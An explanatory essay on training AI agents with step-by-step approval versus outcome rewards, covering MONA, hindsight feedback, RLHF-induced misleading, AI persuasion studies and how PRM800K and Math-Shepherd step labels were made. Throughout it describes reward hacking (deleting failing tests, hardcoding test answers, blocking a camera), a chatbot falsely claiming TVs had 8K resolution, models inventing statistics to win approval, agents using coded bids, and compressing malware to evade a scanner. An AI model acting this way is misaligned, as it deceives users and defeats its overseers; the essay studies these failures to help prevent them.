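With forward-looking approval, the agent can learn which actions lead towards a reward that is still several steps away. Suppose a box is three pushes from the hole. After one push towards it, two more are needed, and an overseer who expects the agent to make them would estimate the remaining reward at 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. Subtracting 0.01 for the current push gives the action a score of 0.97. A push away from the hole would leave four more to make, for a score of 0.96 − 0.01 = 0.95, so the agent learns to push towards the hole. Using a box to block the camera only lengthens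 the route, because the overseer doesn't count a second delivery as progress.

Judges can make mistakes and still provide useful guidance. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, performance got worse, but some horizon still let the agent do the task well without hacking. The noisier the approval, the longer that horizon had to be. This makes a safe horizon harder to choose, since a long enough one lets the agent find the hack. In a modified grid, the agent had to push one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Developers of a real system won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

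Endorsement also checks single bad steps, which a short horizon doesn't. In the Python environment, an agent could write code that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected answer for each. This code would pass every test without any preparation in the earlier step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent this. A judge who checks only whether each line does what it appears to do might approve the code, but a programmer who judges it as a method of solving the problem would reject it.

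Her refusal also has to make a larger difference to the reward than it did for the trivial tests. If honest code passes 60 per cent of the tests and the lookup code passes all of them, the difference in approval must exceed 0.4 to make honest code the better choice. Shortening the horizon doesn't lower this figure, because the lookup code earns its higher reward in the same step.

The size of a step therefore matters. If the agent writes both the tests and the code in one step, using trivial tests becomes a single-step hack, which MONA does not protect against. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. An agent that could do serious damage in one action may need very short steps.

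Good plans that the overseer can't understand also go unrewarded, which may reduce performance. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could probably still notice reward hacking and correct it before it did great harm. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them all. They saw MONA as preparation for systems whose reward hacking nobody would notice.

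### Tasks whose results nobody can observe

In the arguments so far, developers could reward results but choose not to. For some tasks, collecting results is expensive at best and often impossible. Ought's examples are forecasts over several decades (such as the long-term consequences of vaccines), government policy, long-range planning and AI alignment research. By contrast, a developer can quickly measure whether a video kept someone watching or whether a short conversation changed someone's mind.

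Ought sees a safety problem in this difference. If AI systems improve fastest where results come quickly, they may become very good at persuasion and at holding people's attention before they can help anyone think about the distant future. Process supervision could correct the imbalance:

1. Nobody can observe the results of some important tasks in time to train on them.
2. People can divide these tasks into steps that a judge can assess now.
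3. If the judge finds every step good, the finished work is good enough to rely on.
4. Process supervision can therefore train systems for these tasks when outcome supervision can't.

Labels for tasks whose results don't exist yet are automatically result-blind, because the judge can't know the result. Whether the labels have to record correctness or endorsement depends on the claim that good steps produce good work.

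Suppose a system has to forecast how well a new vaccine will protect people after 30 years. It finds every trial of the vaccine, reports the figures accurately and combines them correctly. The longest trial lasted two years. Protection showed no sign of weakening in any trial, so the system concludes that the best estimate from these data is that protection will last. A judge who checks each step against the trials could pass them all. But a specialist asked to approve the method would want records of older vaccines of the same type, because some of those records go back decades. Step correctness labels are therefore enough only if somebody has already chosen a sound method, and if the system chooses its own, a person has to judge that choice as well.

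A mistaken approval is harder to discover here than in mathematics, where a wrong final answer can reveal a bad method the same day. If the specialist overlooks a weakness in the forecast, nobody may notice the error for 30 years. This limits how far the existing experiments support the argument. Uesato and colleagues recommend process-based feedback where results can't be measured reliably and completely, but they studied word problems with known answers. Researchers could also check success in all three MONA environments.

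Developers could test a forecasting method by giving it only information available in 1990 and comparing its forecasts with what happened. The comparison would help a specialist decide whether to trust the method. But if developers automatically keep whichever version of the system scores best on old questions, they are rewarding results again. A version could then get the best score by recalling events after 1990 from its training data, and its score would not measure how well it forecasts the next 30 years.

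## When endorsement in advance is mistaken or won by persuasion

The specialist who overlooks a weakness in a 30-year forecast makes an honest mistake that another specialist might have caught. Training can make such mistakes systematic. If a system is rewarded whenever a person approves, training reinforces whatever makes people more likely to approve, including pleasant falsehoods.

### Approving what merely sounds good

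Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that feedback given before the judge sees an outcome has this effect, and that showing the judge a simulated outcome first largely removes it. Their main test case is a shopping chatbot. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution, and she can buy one of three products or none. The chatbot can see a table of every product's features, but the customer can't, so she has to rely on what it tells her.

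Her true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product that doesn't meet her requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. If the cheapest 8K TV costs $1,500 and she pays $1,850 for another, her utility is 0.81.

During training, a large language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. With immediate feedback, it compared them as soon as they ended. With hindsight feedback, it first chose a product and learned whether the product met the requirement. The table shows the results for one small chatbot, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

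| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that two of the three products had 8K resolution. None did, and the chatbot trained on hindsight said so.

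Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots. Right after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product, was 64 per cent for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 23 per cent for the other.

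An immediate rating depends on what the customer believes after the conversation, which the chatbot has shaped. The simulator isn't given the conversation, so what the chatbot says can't bias its prediction upward. Even an inaccurate simulator should therefore help, and the result with the smaller model supports this.

Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a judge can miss. Suppose she has seen the first *N* steps after the conversation. Her comparison of two courses of events can then be wrong by at most

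γ^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ again makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the whole future is worth at most 10 points. The limit is 9 points at *N* = 0, 3.1 points after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. This is a worst case, and it takes for granted that the judge sees what really happened. An agent that can arrange how its results look would break that assumption.

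The shopping experiment doesn't show whether the customer needed hindsight or just the facts. A television's resolution is the same before and after someone buys it, so a judge with the features table could have rejected the false claim without knowing what the customer went on to buy. Christiano's condition for guiding a system by approval was that the judge knows everything the system knows, and this customer knew much less. The results are strong evidence against training on quick satisfaction ratings, but weaker evidence against approval from a judge who has the facts and time to use them.

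### What hindsight feedback gives up

Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight feedback encourages multi-step reward hacking. They cite their loan task, where hacking returned once approval depended on a frozen model's later decision. They would keep approval in advance and use scalable oversight to deal with single bad steps, such as a false claim about a television. Scalable oversight methods help people judge work they couldn't judge well unaided, but Farquhar and colleagues concede that every method proposed so far works only up to a point.

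The two findings are compatible because the researchers built their tasks differently. In the shop task, the measured result was a good one, since a customer who gets a suitable product at a low price is better off. In the loan task, the researchers deliberately made the measured result a bad one, since the applicant's nationality always determined which decision was rewarded. Hindsight helps when the measured result is more trustworthy than the judge's expectation, but it does harm when the system has learned to game that result. For example, a developer who sees a pass rate of 100 per cent may think better of an agent than she did beforehand, unless she also sees that five tests are missing.

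Neither group tested the other's problem. Liang and colleagues studied one decision after a short conversation, which leaves little room for a trick that takes many steps, and they say complex, multi-stage processes would need a more adaptive simulation. The language-model tasks in the MONA experiments had no user for an agent to please with a comforting answer. The evidence favours judging in hindsight for one-off advice whose results are easy to check. Approval in advance seems the better choice for an agent that acts over many steps and can influence how its results look, though the evidence comes from small environments that researchers built to show the problem.

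### Winning approval by persuasion

A judge who has all the facts may still be persuaded that a wrong answer is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human feedback (RLHF) teaches a model to argue for wrong answers when nobody intends it to. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that they accepted.

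| Task | Source of the reward in training | Accepted before training (%) | Accepted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A model of people's verdicts on such answers | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions | A model of chatbot users' general preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but hardly changed how many were correct. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. But the model's code was more tangled, so they had to rely on their tests instead of reading it, and its wrong programs could pass every test they wrote. On the questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stuck to one line of argument,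 while the untrained model had often contradicted itself. The model misled people far less often when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, so the problem came from the imperfect reward.

Those models were small even for 2024. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent systems. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and each did about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. Among participants who had opposed the proposal at first, 48 per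 cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. An overseer inclined to refuse a plan would start from a similar position to those participants.

Much of the advantage seems to come from the volume of claims. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held them to human message lengths and writing speeds, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also barely noticed falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the feeling that the other side had made things up.

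A developer can limit how much an agent may write in support of a proposal. If an overseer needs two minutes to check a claim, 12 claims take her 24 minutes and 37 take more than an hour. She is likely to check the shorter list and skim the longer one.

The participants were survey volunteers discussing politics, and nobody has shown that trained overseers deciding on an agent's plans would be persuaded as easily. Knowledge helped only a little, with an AI advantage of 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones. The AI systems' effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This is less reassuring for training than for elections, because a developer may record an approval minutes after the overseer reads the argument. Asking her again a week later, before her label is used in training, would catch some approvals she no longer stands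 by.

MONA removes the agent's incentive to flatter the overseer now to gain her trust later, but not its incentive to persuade her to approve the current action. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer judges it can make single-step reward hacking more likely. Endorsement makes such explanations hard to avoid, because the overseer has to understand why a method should work, and the system that proposed it is often the easiest source of reasons. She could instead get an explanation from a colleague, or from a separate model that isn't rewarded when she approves.

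### Good methods that nobody understands

An overseer who resists every bad argument will also refuse some excellent plans. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, experts first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues expect that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

The short horizon isn't to blame for this. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval of each action equals the true value of the situation it leads to. The agent then picks the action with the highest

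immediate reward + expected value of everything that follows, if the agent acts as well as possible from there

and this is exactly what ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximise. The loss comes from the overseer's estimates. Suppose an expert gives the usual move a 50 per cent chance of winning and Move 37 a 40 per cent chance, when the true figure for Move 37 is 60. An agent trained on her estimates plays the usual move and gives up ten percentage points. An overseer with more time, or with a team and an analysis program, might recover part of that.

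Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on what the other incomprehensible plans would do. Let *p* be the probability that a high-scoring plan nobody understands is in fact good, *G* the gain if it is, and *L* the loss if it isn't. Refusing all such plans pays off when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *p* × *G*

With *p* = 0.9, a gain of 10 and a loss of 200, refusal avoids an expected loss of 20 and forgoes an expected gain of 9. In Go, *p* is close to 1 because the rules define winning exactly, and the worst outcome is a lost game. A company that trains an agent to make money has no such exact definition of success. A plan that puzzles everyone and scores well may be a discovery, or it may exploit a fault in the score. Farquhar and colleagues warn that people can't be relied on to tell which, so the company doesn't know *p*. It can still often judge whether the possible loss, *L*, is large, and this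 is a better guide to when approval is worth requiring.

### Short-horizon training and long-term aims

Short-horizon training rewards an agent for one step at a time, but that doesn't determine how far ahead the agent thinks. Language models learn by predicting the next fragment of text, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made this argument in a 2020 post, *Arguments against myopic training*. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model could pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged, for instance because its developers had given it a character of its own. They claim only that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create.

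Approval that looks ahead might encourage long-term aims. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in his report *Scheming AIs* that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the current episode (one attempt at a task), and that such goals could motivate it to deceive its developers. His argument also covers training on short episodes when its purpose is to produce long-term optimisation. MONA fits that description fairly well. An overseer who rewards each step for its usefulness over the next year is teaching the agent to work out what will be useful over that period. She can't tell from her approvals whether the agent has come to want those results or only the approval.

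Ngo also doubted that approval has much advantage over an ordinary reward. He argued that a judge who could give perfect approval could also supply a perfect reward for long-horizon training, at least where there are few actions to choose from. One way is to reward each action with its approval minus the highest approval available at that step. If thorough tests have an approval of 0.9 and trivial ones 0.2, the rewards become 0 and −0.7. The highest total an agent can get is then 0, which it gets by taking the most approved action at every step, however long its horizon.

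The replies to Ngo mostly granted this for perfect judges and turned to imperfect ones. If an agent is rewarded for gathering berries, a small mistake in the reward may make it worthwhile for the agent to seize control of everything that could stop it gathering more. A small mistake in approval is less likely to do so, because the supervisor would see the agent trying to seize control and disapprove. She could also put that disapproval into a reward, but people seem to be better at judging a proposed action than at writing a reward that covers every case in advance.

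Farquhar and colleagues give a more realistic example of a harmless mistake. An agent trained to make a profit discovers that it can extort money by emailing malicious software, but a scanner catches the code. With ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An overseer may never have thought about compression, but she also has no reason to rate a compressed email above an uncompressed one, so MONA doesn't teach the agent to compress. Her ignorance is harmless here because MONA reinforces only actions in which she sees a benefit. Persuasion removes that safeguard because the agent can convince her that an action is beneficial.

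Byrnes, who is somewhat sceptical of process-based supervision, stresses that the version he learned from Karnofsky isn't meant to be a complete solution to safety. While a system is thinking, isolation stops it from acting on any aims of its own, but a person still has to read its proposal afterwards.

### Sound parts in an unsound whole

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* describes process supervision as "safety by construction". If people understand the role of every component and have good reason to think that it fills that role, the whole system may avoid gaming its measures. A commenter on the post doubted that this holds as systems grow, because people might predict a system's behaviour better by knowing which result it was optimised for, and in which environment, than by reading thousands of lines of human-written code. Hand-written and optimised systems can both fail on adversarial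 inputs, but developers can probably generate such inputs automatically for the optimised system and guard against them. The commenter would therefore consider using scarce human attention to specify the result well.

The commenter is right that an objective can be a good guide to behaviour. Anyone who knows that an agent was trained only to raise the pass rate can predict that it may delete failing tests. But the developer still needs a way to stop it. Specifying the result better would help if she could think of every trick beforehand, but the difficulty of doing that is what made approval attractive in the first place.

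The doubt about components is harder to answer. Ought's procedure for finding out whether iron supplements work has components that search, filter and summarise. If researchers tend to leave disappointing trials unpublished, the summary will exaggerate the benefit even if every component works correctly, because none of them is meant to look for missing trials. A judge who endorses the components one by one can miss this gap, whereas a specialist who sees the whole procedure might notice it.

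Several agents can produce the same problem together. In an auction task that Farquhar and colleagues report as inconclusive, agents tried using opening bids of 0.01 or 0.0001 as a code for how much each could afford. Someone judging either bid on its own would see an ordinary low bid. The agents didn't settle on the code, but it shows how little a person may learn from a single action they approve.

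Ought expects developers to face strong pressure to tune components for the performance of the whole system, including components that people understand at first. After that tuning, people can no longer interpret each component separately. A system could in principle reject such changes to itself, but Ought's account of how assumes a fairly sharp distinction between components with a clear role and those without one.

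### Which objections also apply to correctness labels

The evidence on persuasion applies directly to step correctness labels, because Wen and colleagues asked their evaluators only whether an output was correct. Labeling single steps might help, since a person with ten minutes can check one line more thoroughly than a whole program. Wen and colleagues left such detailed feedback for others to test. Labeling steps would do little to expose an invented statistic unless the labeler could look it up.

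The shopping chatbot is easier to judge by correctness labels than by approval. A labeler with the features table can check whether a television has 8K resolution, however pleasant the conversation was, though a labeler without the table would be as easy to fool as the customer. The customer's satisfaction depends on both the television's actual resolution and her hopes for the purchase.

The objection about methods that nobody understands mostly doesn't apply to correctness labels when the steps are statements. A computer can verify a long proof line by line even when no mathematician can see why its strategy works. This advantage is lost if a person has to follow each line before approving it. Correctness labels also can't be used to judge AlphaGo's Move 37, because a move in Go is neither true nor false.

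A model may have long-term aims that its training never rewarded, whether its judges checked facts or approved plans, so this concern applies equally to correctness labels and human endorsement. Correctness labels are worse at handling plans that are unsound as a whole even though each step is sound. An overseer can ask to see the whole plan and refuse it, but a labeler who must decide whether each step is true cannot record that the whole plan is bad.

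## What human labelers were asked in the first two datasets

The question a labeler is asked limits what she can record. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind collected their step labels in 2022. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI followed in 2023 with PRM800K, which is about eighty times larger. Both teams described what they asked labelers to do in enough detail to answer the three questions about a label, which are whether the labeler judged a step or a method, whether she recorded correctness or approval, and whether she judged without knowing the result.

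### DeepMind's search for the first major mistake

DeepMind's annotators worked on school word problems from GSM8K. For each problem, they saw the dataset's reference solution and a solution written by the model trained to imitate human solutions. They were asked to identify the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the correct solution "without undoing that step".

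That one choice labeled every step before the first major mistake "correct" and every step from that mistake on "incorrect". The training set has 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions, or a little over six per solution. The labels come from 1,560 human decisions, though an annotator has to check the early steps to find the first mistake.

The face-mask solution fails the first half of the definition because a day doesn't contain two days. The second half matters when a step contains no false statement but rules out the right answer. For example, when solving x² + x = 0, whose solutions are 0 and −1, a model might write "Assume that x is not 0." An assumption isn't a false statement, but the model can't find the solution 0 without dropping it, so the step is a major mistake.

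Neither half of DeepMind's definition concerns the method used. When the doctor's agent typed a patient's name into a web search, it stated nothing incorrect, and it could still reach the diagnosis without undoing the search. An annotator following the definition would have to mark that step correct.

For the agent that deletes five failing tests, the verdict would depend on the reference solution. If the reference is just a pass rate of 100 per cent, the deletion is fine. If it is a repaired program with all 50 tests in place, the deletion is a major mistake, because the agent would have to restore the tests to match it. In that case the person who wrote the reference solution has decided what is acceptable, and the annotator only checks whether the agent can still reach that solution.

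### Two agreement figures for two tasks

Uesato and colleagues tested candidate annotators on solutions where three of the researchers had agreed about the first major mistake. Candidates had to get at least three out of four right, and 21 of the 91 joined the pool. Two people labeled the same solution for a fifth of the training problems, and the researchers discarded the work of four annotators who agreed with others less than 75 per cent of the time. On inspection, those four had usually been the ones in error. Discarding their work removed 21 per cent of the data and left 530 of 675 problems.

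The remaining annotators agreed on the first mistake 92 per cent of the time. They also judged a separate set of solutions, all with right final answers, which the researchers used to measure trace errors. There the question was whether the whole solution was correct, and annotators agreed 87 per cent of the time. The two percentages look similar, but Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, is .915 for the first task and .34 for the second:

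κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Working backwards from the published figures, chance agreement was somewhere around 6 per cent in the first task and about 80 per cent in the second. People who guess will seldom name the same step out of six or seven. But when nearly every solution looks fine, they will agree most of the time without reading anything. For example, two annotators who each passed 89 per cent of solutions at random would agree on

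0.89² + 0.11² = 0.80

or 80 per cent of them. Part of the distance between .915 and .34 therefore comes from the form of the question, so the two figures don't measure how much harder one task is. The .915 is also slightly too high, because the researchers had removed unreliable annotators on the basis of the same solutions.

However, the second task does seem to have been harder. Uesato and colleagues observed that a solution with a wrong answer often contains one clear mistake, while mistakes behind a right answer can be subtle. Their counts are consistent with this, since when the PRM selected among the imitating model's solutions, at least one annotator reported an error in 13 of the 200 right-answer solutions, but both did in only one.

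Some of these disagreements had little to do with reasoning. Uesato and colleagues print five randomly chosen solutions with a reported trace error. They consider one of them correct, but an annotator had rejected it because of a blank line before the final answer. In another, the rejected step correctly gives $6 as the cost of 60 cookies at 10 cents each, but its calculator note multiplies by 0.1000000000000002. Annotators agreed least on the labels for right-answer solutions, which matter most to the safety argument about trace errors.

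The reference solution also somewhat influenced how annotators thought about a problem. Uesato and colleagues at first asked annotators to correct the mistaken step, but stopped doing so, partly because annotators tried to keep their corrections close to the reference solution even when the model had begun a different, valid approach. This doesn't show that annotators rejected valid steps for departing from the reference, since writing a correction is a different task from finding a mistake. But an annotator who has the reference can check a step either by working through the reasoning or by looking for the same number in the reference, and the label is the same either way.

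### OpenAI's three labels

PRM800K covers harder problems, from the MATH collection of competition mathematics. Its labelers rated each step as positive, neutral or negative. Lightman and colleagues define these labels differently in the main text of their paper and in an appendix. OpenAI also published the labelers' instructions, which call the ratings Great, Okay and Bad. The table gives the instructions for the project's second phase, which produced about 95 per cent of the labels.

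| Label | Main text | Appendix D | Instructions to labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Correct and reasonable | Meets the conditions for neutral and also progresses towards the solution | Correct, quick to verify, fits the earlier steps, and a sensible thing to try |
| Neutral | Ambiguous, for example subtly misleading, or a poor suggestion that is technically valid | Appropriate in context, reasonable, correct, and with only easily verified computations | Correct, quick to verify and appropriate, but redundant or stalling |
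| Negative | Incorrect or unreasonable | Everything else | Wrong, hard to verify, off topic, an unreasonable thing to attempt, an obvious dead end, and several similar faults |

Under the paper's two definitions, the same ordinary step can get different labels. Restating the problem is positive by the main text because it is correct and reasonable, but neutral by the appendix because it makes no progress. A poor but technically valid suggestion is neutral by the main text, but negative by the appendix if the labeler finds it unreasonable. The appendix is the better guide to the data because it agrees with the instructions labelers worked from. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024), which used PRM800K to test a method for detecting reasoning failures, similarly describes a neutral step as one that neither contributes meaningfully nor detracts.

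In one released example, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 20. The model's first line states the goal of finding the largest number that divides both, and the labeler rates it 0, for neutral. The second line is a plan to break both numbers into prime factors and look for the common ones, which also gets a 0. The third line gives 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is really 320,000, and the labeler rates it −1.

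The second rating is for a proposal to factor both numbers, which is the right method for this problem and the one the reference solution uses. The labeler could have rated it positive as a sensible thing to try, but gave it the same rating as a line that only repeats the question. Another labeler might have decided differently, because OpenAI left the boundary between Great and Okay to individual judgement. A positive or neutral label is therefore poor evidence of whether a labeler approved of a method or had doubts about it.

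### The answer without the solution

Like DeepMind's annotators, OpenAI's labelers knew the right answer, which the labeling screen displayed beside the problem. Unlike them, they had no reference solution. Lightman and colleagues withheld it to avoid biasing labelers towards one particular path. They supplied the answer because it can help labelers clear up their own misunderstandings. (The released data files contain the reference solutions as well, so someone who looks only at the files might assume that the labelers had seen them.)

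In phase 1 of the labeling, the model proposed several possible next steps, the labeler rated each, and the solution continued from a randomly selected positive one. If all were negative, the labeler could write a step instead. Solutions often contained long runs of neutral steps that sounded sensible but made no progress. In phase 2, labelers received complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

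Lightman and colleagues had two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. It makes outcome and step supervision easier to compare, because both kinds of label then carry the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. It also keeps the human work similar for both, because a person who can't check the final answer has to look for a mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct.

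| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly (%) | 85.1 | 13.2 | 14.2 |
| Correct steps (%) | 58.6 | 74.1 | 73.1 |

Phase 2 has a smaller share of correct solutions than phase 1 but a larger share of correct steps. The researchers selected wrong-answer solutions that their current PRM rated highly, since the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. A convincing wrong solution probably has many sound steps before its first bad one, and labelers stopped labeling there. In phase 1, labelers also rated many bad alternatives to good steps.

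This selection makes PRM800K a poor source of trace errors. Solutions with correct answers entered phase 2 only when the researchers added them by hand or the automatic grading was wrong. The dataset therefore has many labels on steps that lead to a wrong answer, but few on bad steps that don't lead to one.

Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After they discarded quality-control labels and solutions that labelers could not finish, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems remained for training. Before phase 2, every labeler rated 30 test questions and had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75 per cent of the time. The researchers also mixed test questions into the ordinary work to help them remove labelers whose quality slipped. The 75 per cent threshold measures agreement with the researchers, not between labelers, so it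 can't be compared with DeepMind's κ.

### How far "reasonable" goes towards endorsement

The words "reasonable" and "appropriate in context" are the closest thing to endorsement in PRM800K. Under the instructions, "appropriate" means only that a step fits the steps before it, and a step that points out an earlier mistake also qualifies. "Reasonable" refers to the choice of method, and labelers were to ask whether a smart person might try it while solving the problem.

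A correct step could therefore get a negative label for its method. One example in the instructions is finding the last digit of 2 to the power 10,000. A model could propose to compute all 3,011 digits of the number and read off the last one. This would work, and the proposal contains no false statement. But a labeler should mark it Bad, because it is an unreasonable approach when the last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in a short cycle (2, 4, 8, 6). Computing the first few powers is fine, since it helps to reveal the cycle. If the model continues without noticing the pattern, the labeler should switch from Great to Okay somewhere between the sixth power and the tenth.

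Labelers also had to reject correct steps that were hard to check. OpenAI allowed them about 30 seconds per step, a calculator and a quick web search for a theorem. If they needed pencil and paper to check a step, they had to rate it Bad, because the model hadn't explained it well enough. These labels are consistent with the argument that process supervision keeps reasoning readable.

Not every dataset has such a rule. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), the ProcessBench benchmark counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* trained its verifier on labels that mark the first unjustified step, so a true step with an incomplete explanation can be labeled wrong in one dataset and right in another. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference explains most of its verifier's performance gap on ProcessBench, but reports no direct test.

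At the last step, labelers also had to check that the solution was complete. This was the only check that required them to consider the solution as a whole. If a model solves x² + x = 0 by dividing by x "if x is not 0" and then answers x = −1, the division is fine but the answer is Bad, because the model never considered x = 0. OpenAI applied the same rule to proofs. A model that has to show that every solution is a whole number can't stop after finding −1, even though the claim is true and the missing solution is also a whole number.

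One instruction comes surprisingly close to endorsement in advance. OpenAI told labelers that a step could be Great even if it turned out to be the wrong direction, as long as this wasn't immediately obvious, because the model should learn to recover from attempts that fail. A labeler who follows this rule approves of an attempt for the reasons that made it sensible at the time. The rule still falls short of the four conditions for endorsement in advance:

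- She judges a method only when a single step happens to propose one, and never a whole plan.
- The verdict is her own, so this condition is met.
- She has the right answer beside her, which may tell her that an attempt is going wrong.
- She can see why the method might work, but nobody asks her whether she accepts that way of getting the result.

The last gap is the most serious, and more careful labeling wouldn't close it. In PRM800K, a method is "reasonable" if a capable person might try it. That is a low bar outside mathematics, because a capable programmer might delete failing tests to meet a deadline. Under the instructions, a labeler could rate that deletion unreasonable because no developer wants it, or reasonable because it is an efficient way to raise the pass rate.

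*VersaPRM* (2025) later applied these criteria beyond mathematics, building a PRM for several domains. Its labeling prompt requires a good step to be correct, verifiable, appropriate and insightful, the same four headings used in OpenAI's instructions. "Insightful" again means that the step takes a reasonable direction for solving the problem, even one that proves wrong. None of the four criteria covers whether the person who set the task would object to the method.

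### What happens to neutral labels in scoring

The PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained on these labels predicts the probability that each step is positive, neutral or negative. To get a single score, they had to count neutral as either positive or negative. A step with a 70 per cent chance of being positive, 25 per cent of being neutral and 5 per cent of being negative scores 0.95 if neutral counts as positive and 0.70 if it counts as negative. A solution's score is the product of its step scores, so a solution with ten such steps would score 0.60 or 0.03. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral as positive, though the choice hardly affected which solutions the PRM selected.

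A step's score is then

score = P(positive) + P(neutral) = 1 − P(negative)

and a line that merely stalls can score as well as the insight that solves the problem. The same happened when the large PRM took the place of human labelers for training smaller models. It marked a step as incorrect if the probability of a negative label was above 20 per cent, and as correct otherwise. The step in the example, at 5 per cent, would pass, however its remaining 95 per cent was divided between positive and neutral.

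This merging keeps only the distinction between negative steps and all others. The released record of a step contains its text and rating but no reason for the rating, so a false equation, a true line that takes too long to check and a foolish choice of method all appear as −1. To find the steps that labelers rejected for their method, someone would have to reread the rejected steps and guess. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* describes a negative step as one with an error that leads to an incorrect conclusion, which leaves out steps rejected for their method.

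On the three questions, the two datasets come out much the same:

| | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues (PRM800K) |
|---|---|---|
| **Step or method?** | Step. The annotator finds the first major mistake, and each label covers all the steps so far. | Step, judged in the context of earlier ones. The labeler judges a method only if a step proposes one, and checks the whole solution only for completeness. |
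| **Correctness or approval?** | Correctness, including whether the model can still reach the correct solution. | Correctness, plus whether the step is easy to check and sensible to try. No question about whether anyone would object to the method. |
| **Result-blind?** | No. The annotator saw the reference solution and its answer, though nobody computed the labels from results. | No. The labeler saw the right answer but no reference solution, and nobody computed the labels from results. |

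## Step labels computed from results or written by models

Lightman and colleagues had people label about 75,000 solutions line by line. Few developers can pay for that, so many now compute step labels from final answers or have a second language model mark the steps. They train process reward models (PRMs) on these labels just as they would on human ones, but the labels can record something quite different from what human labels do.

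### Eight attempts to finish a solution

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, label steps without any human judgement. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and estimate it as follows:

1. Cut a solution off after the step that needs a label.
2. Have a language model, the completer, continue from there *N* times, each time to a final answer.
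3. Compare each final answer with the known right one.
4. Compute the label from the number of matches.

The resulting rollout label comes in two forms:

soft label = continuations that reach the right answer / *N*

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, otherwise 0

The table shows three invented cases with *N* = 8. The wrong step is 2x = 2 from the algebra solution, which should have been 2x = 14. Six of the eight continuations check their answer, find the mistake and correct it. The difficult step is a valid substitution in a hard integral, but the completer usually makes a mistake later in the solution. For the plan to delete the failing tests, the "right answer" is a pass rate of 100 per cent.

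| Step | Right answers | Soft label | Hard label | Is the step correct? | Would a person endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x = 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 | no | no |
| Difficult substitution | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Plan to delete the tests | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |

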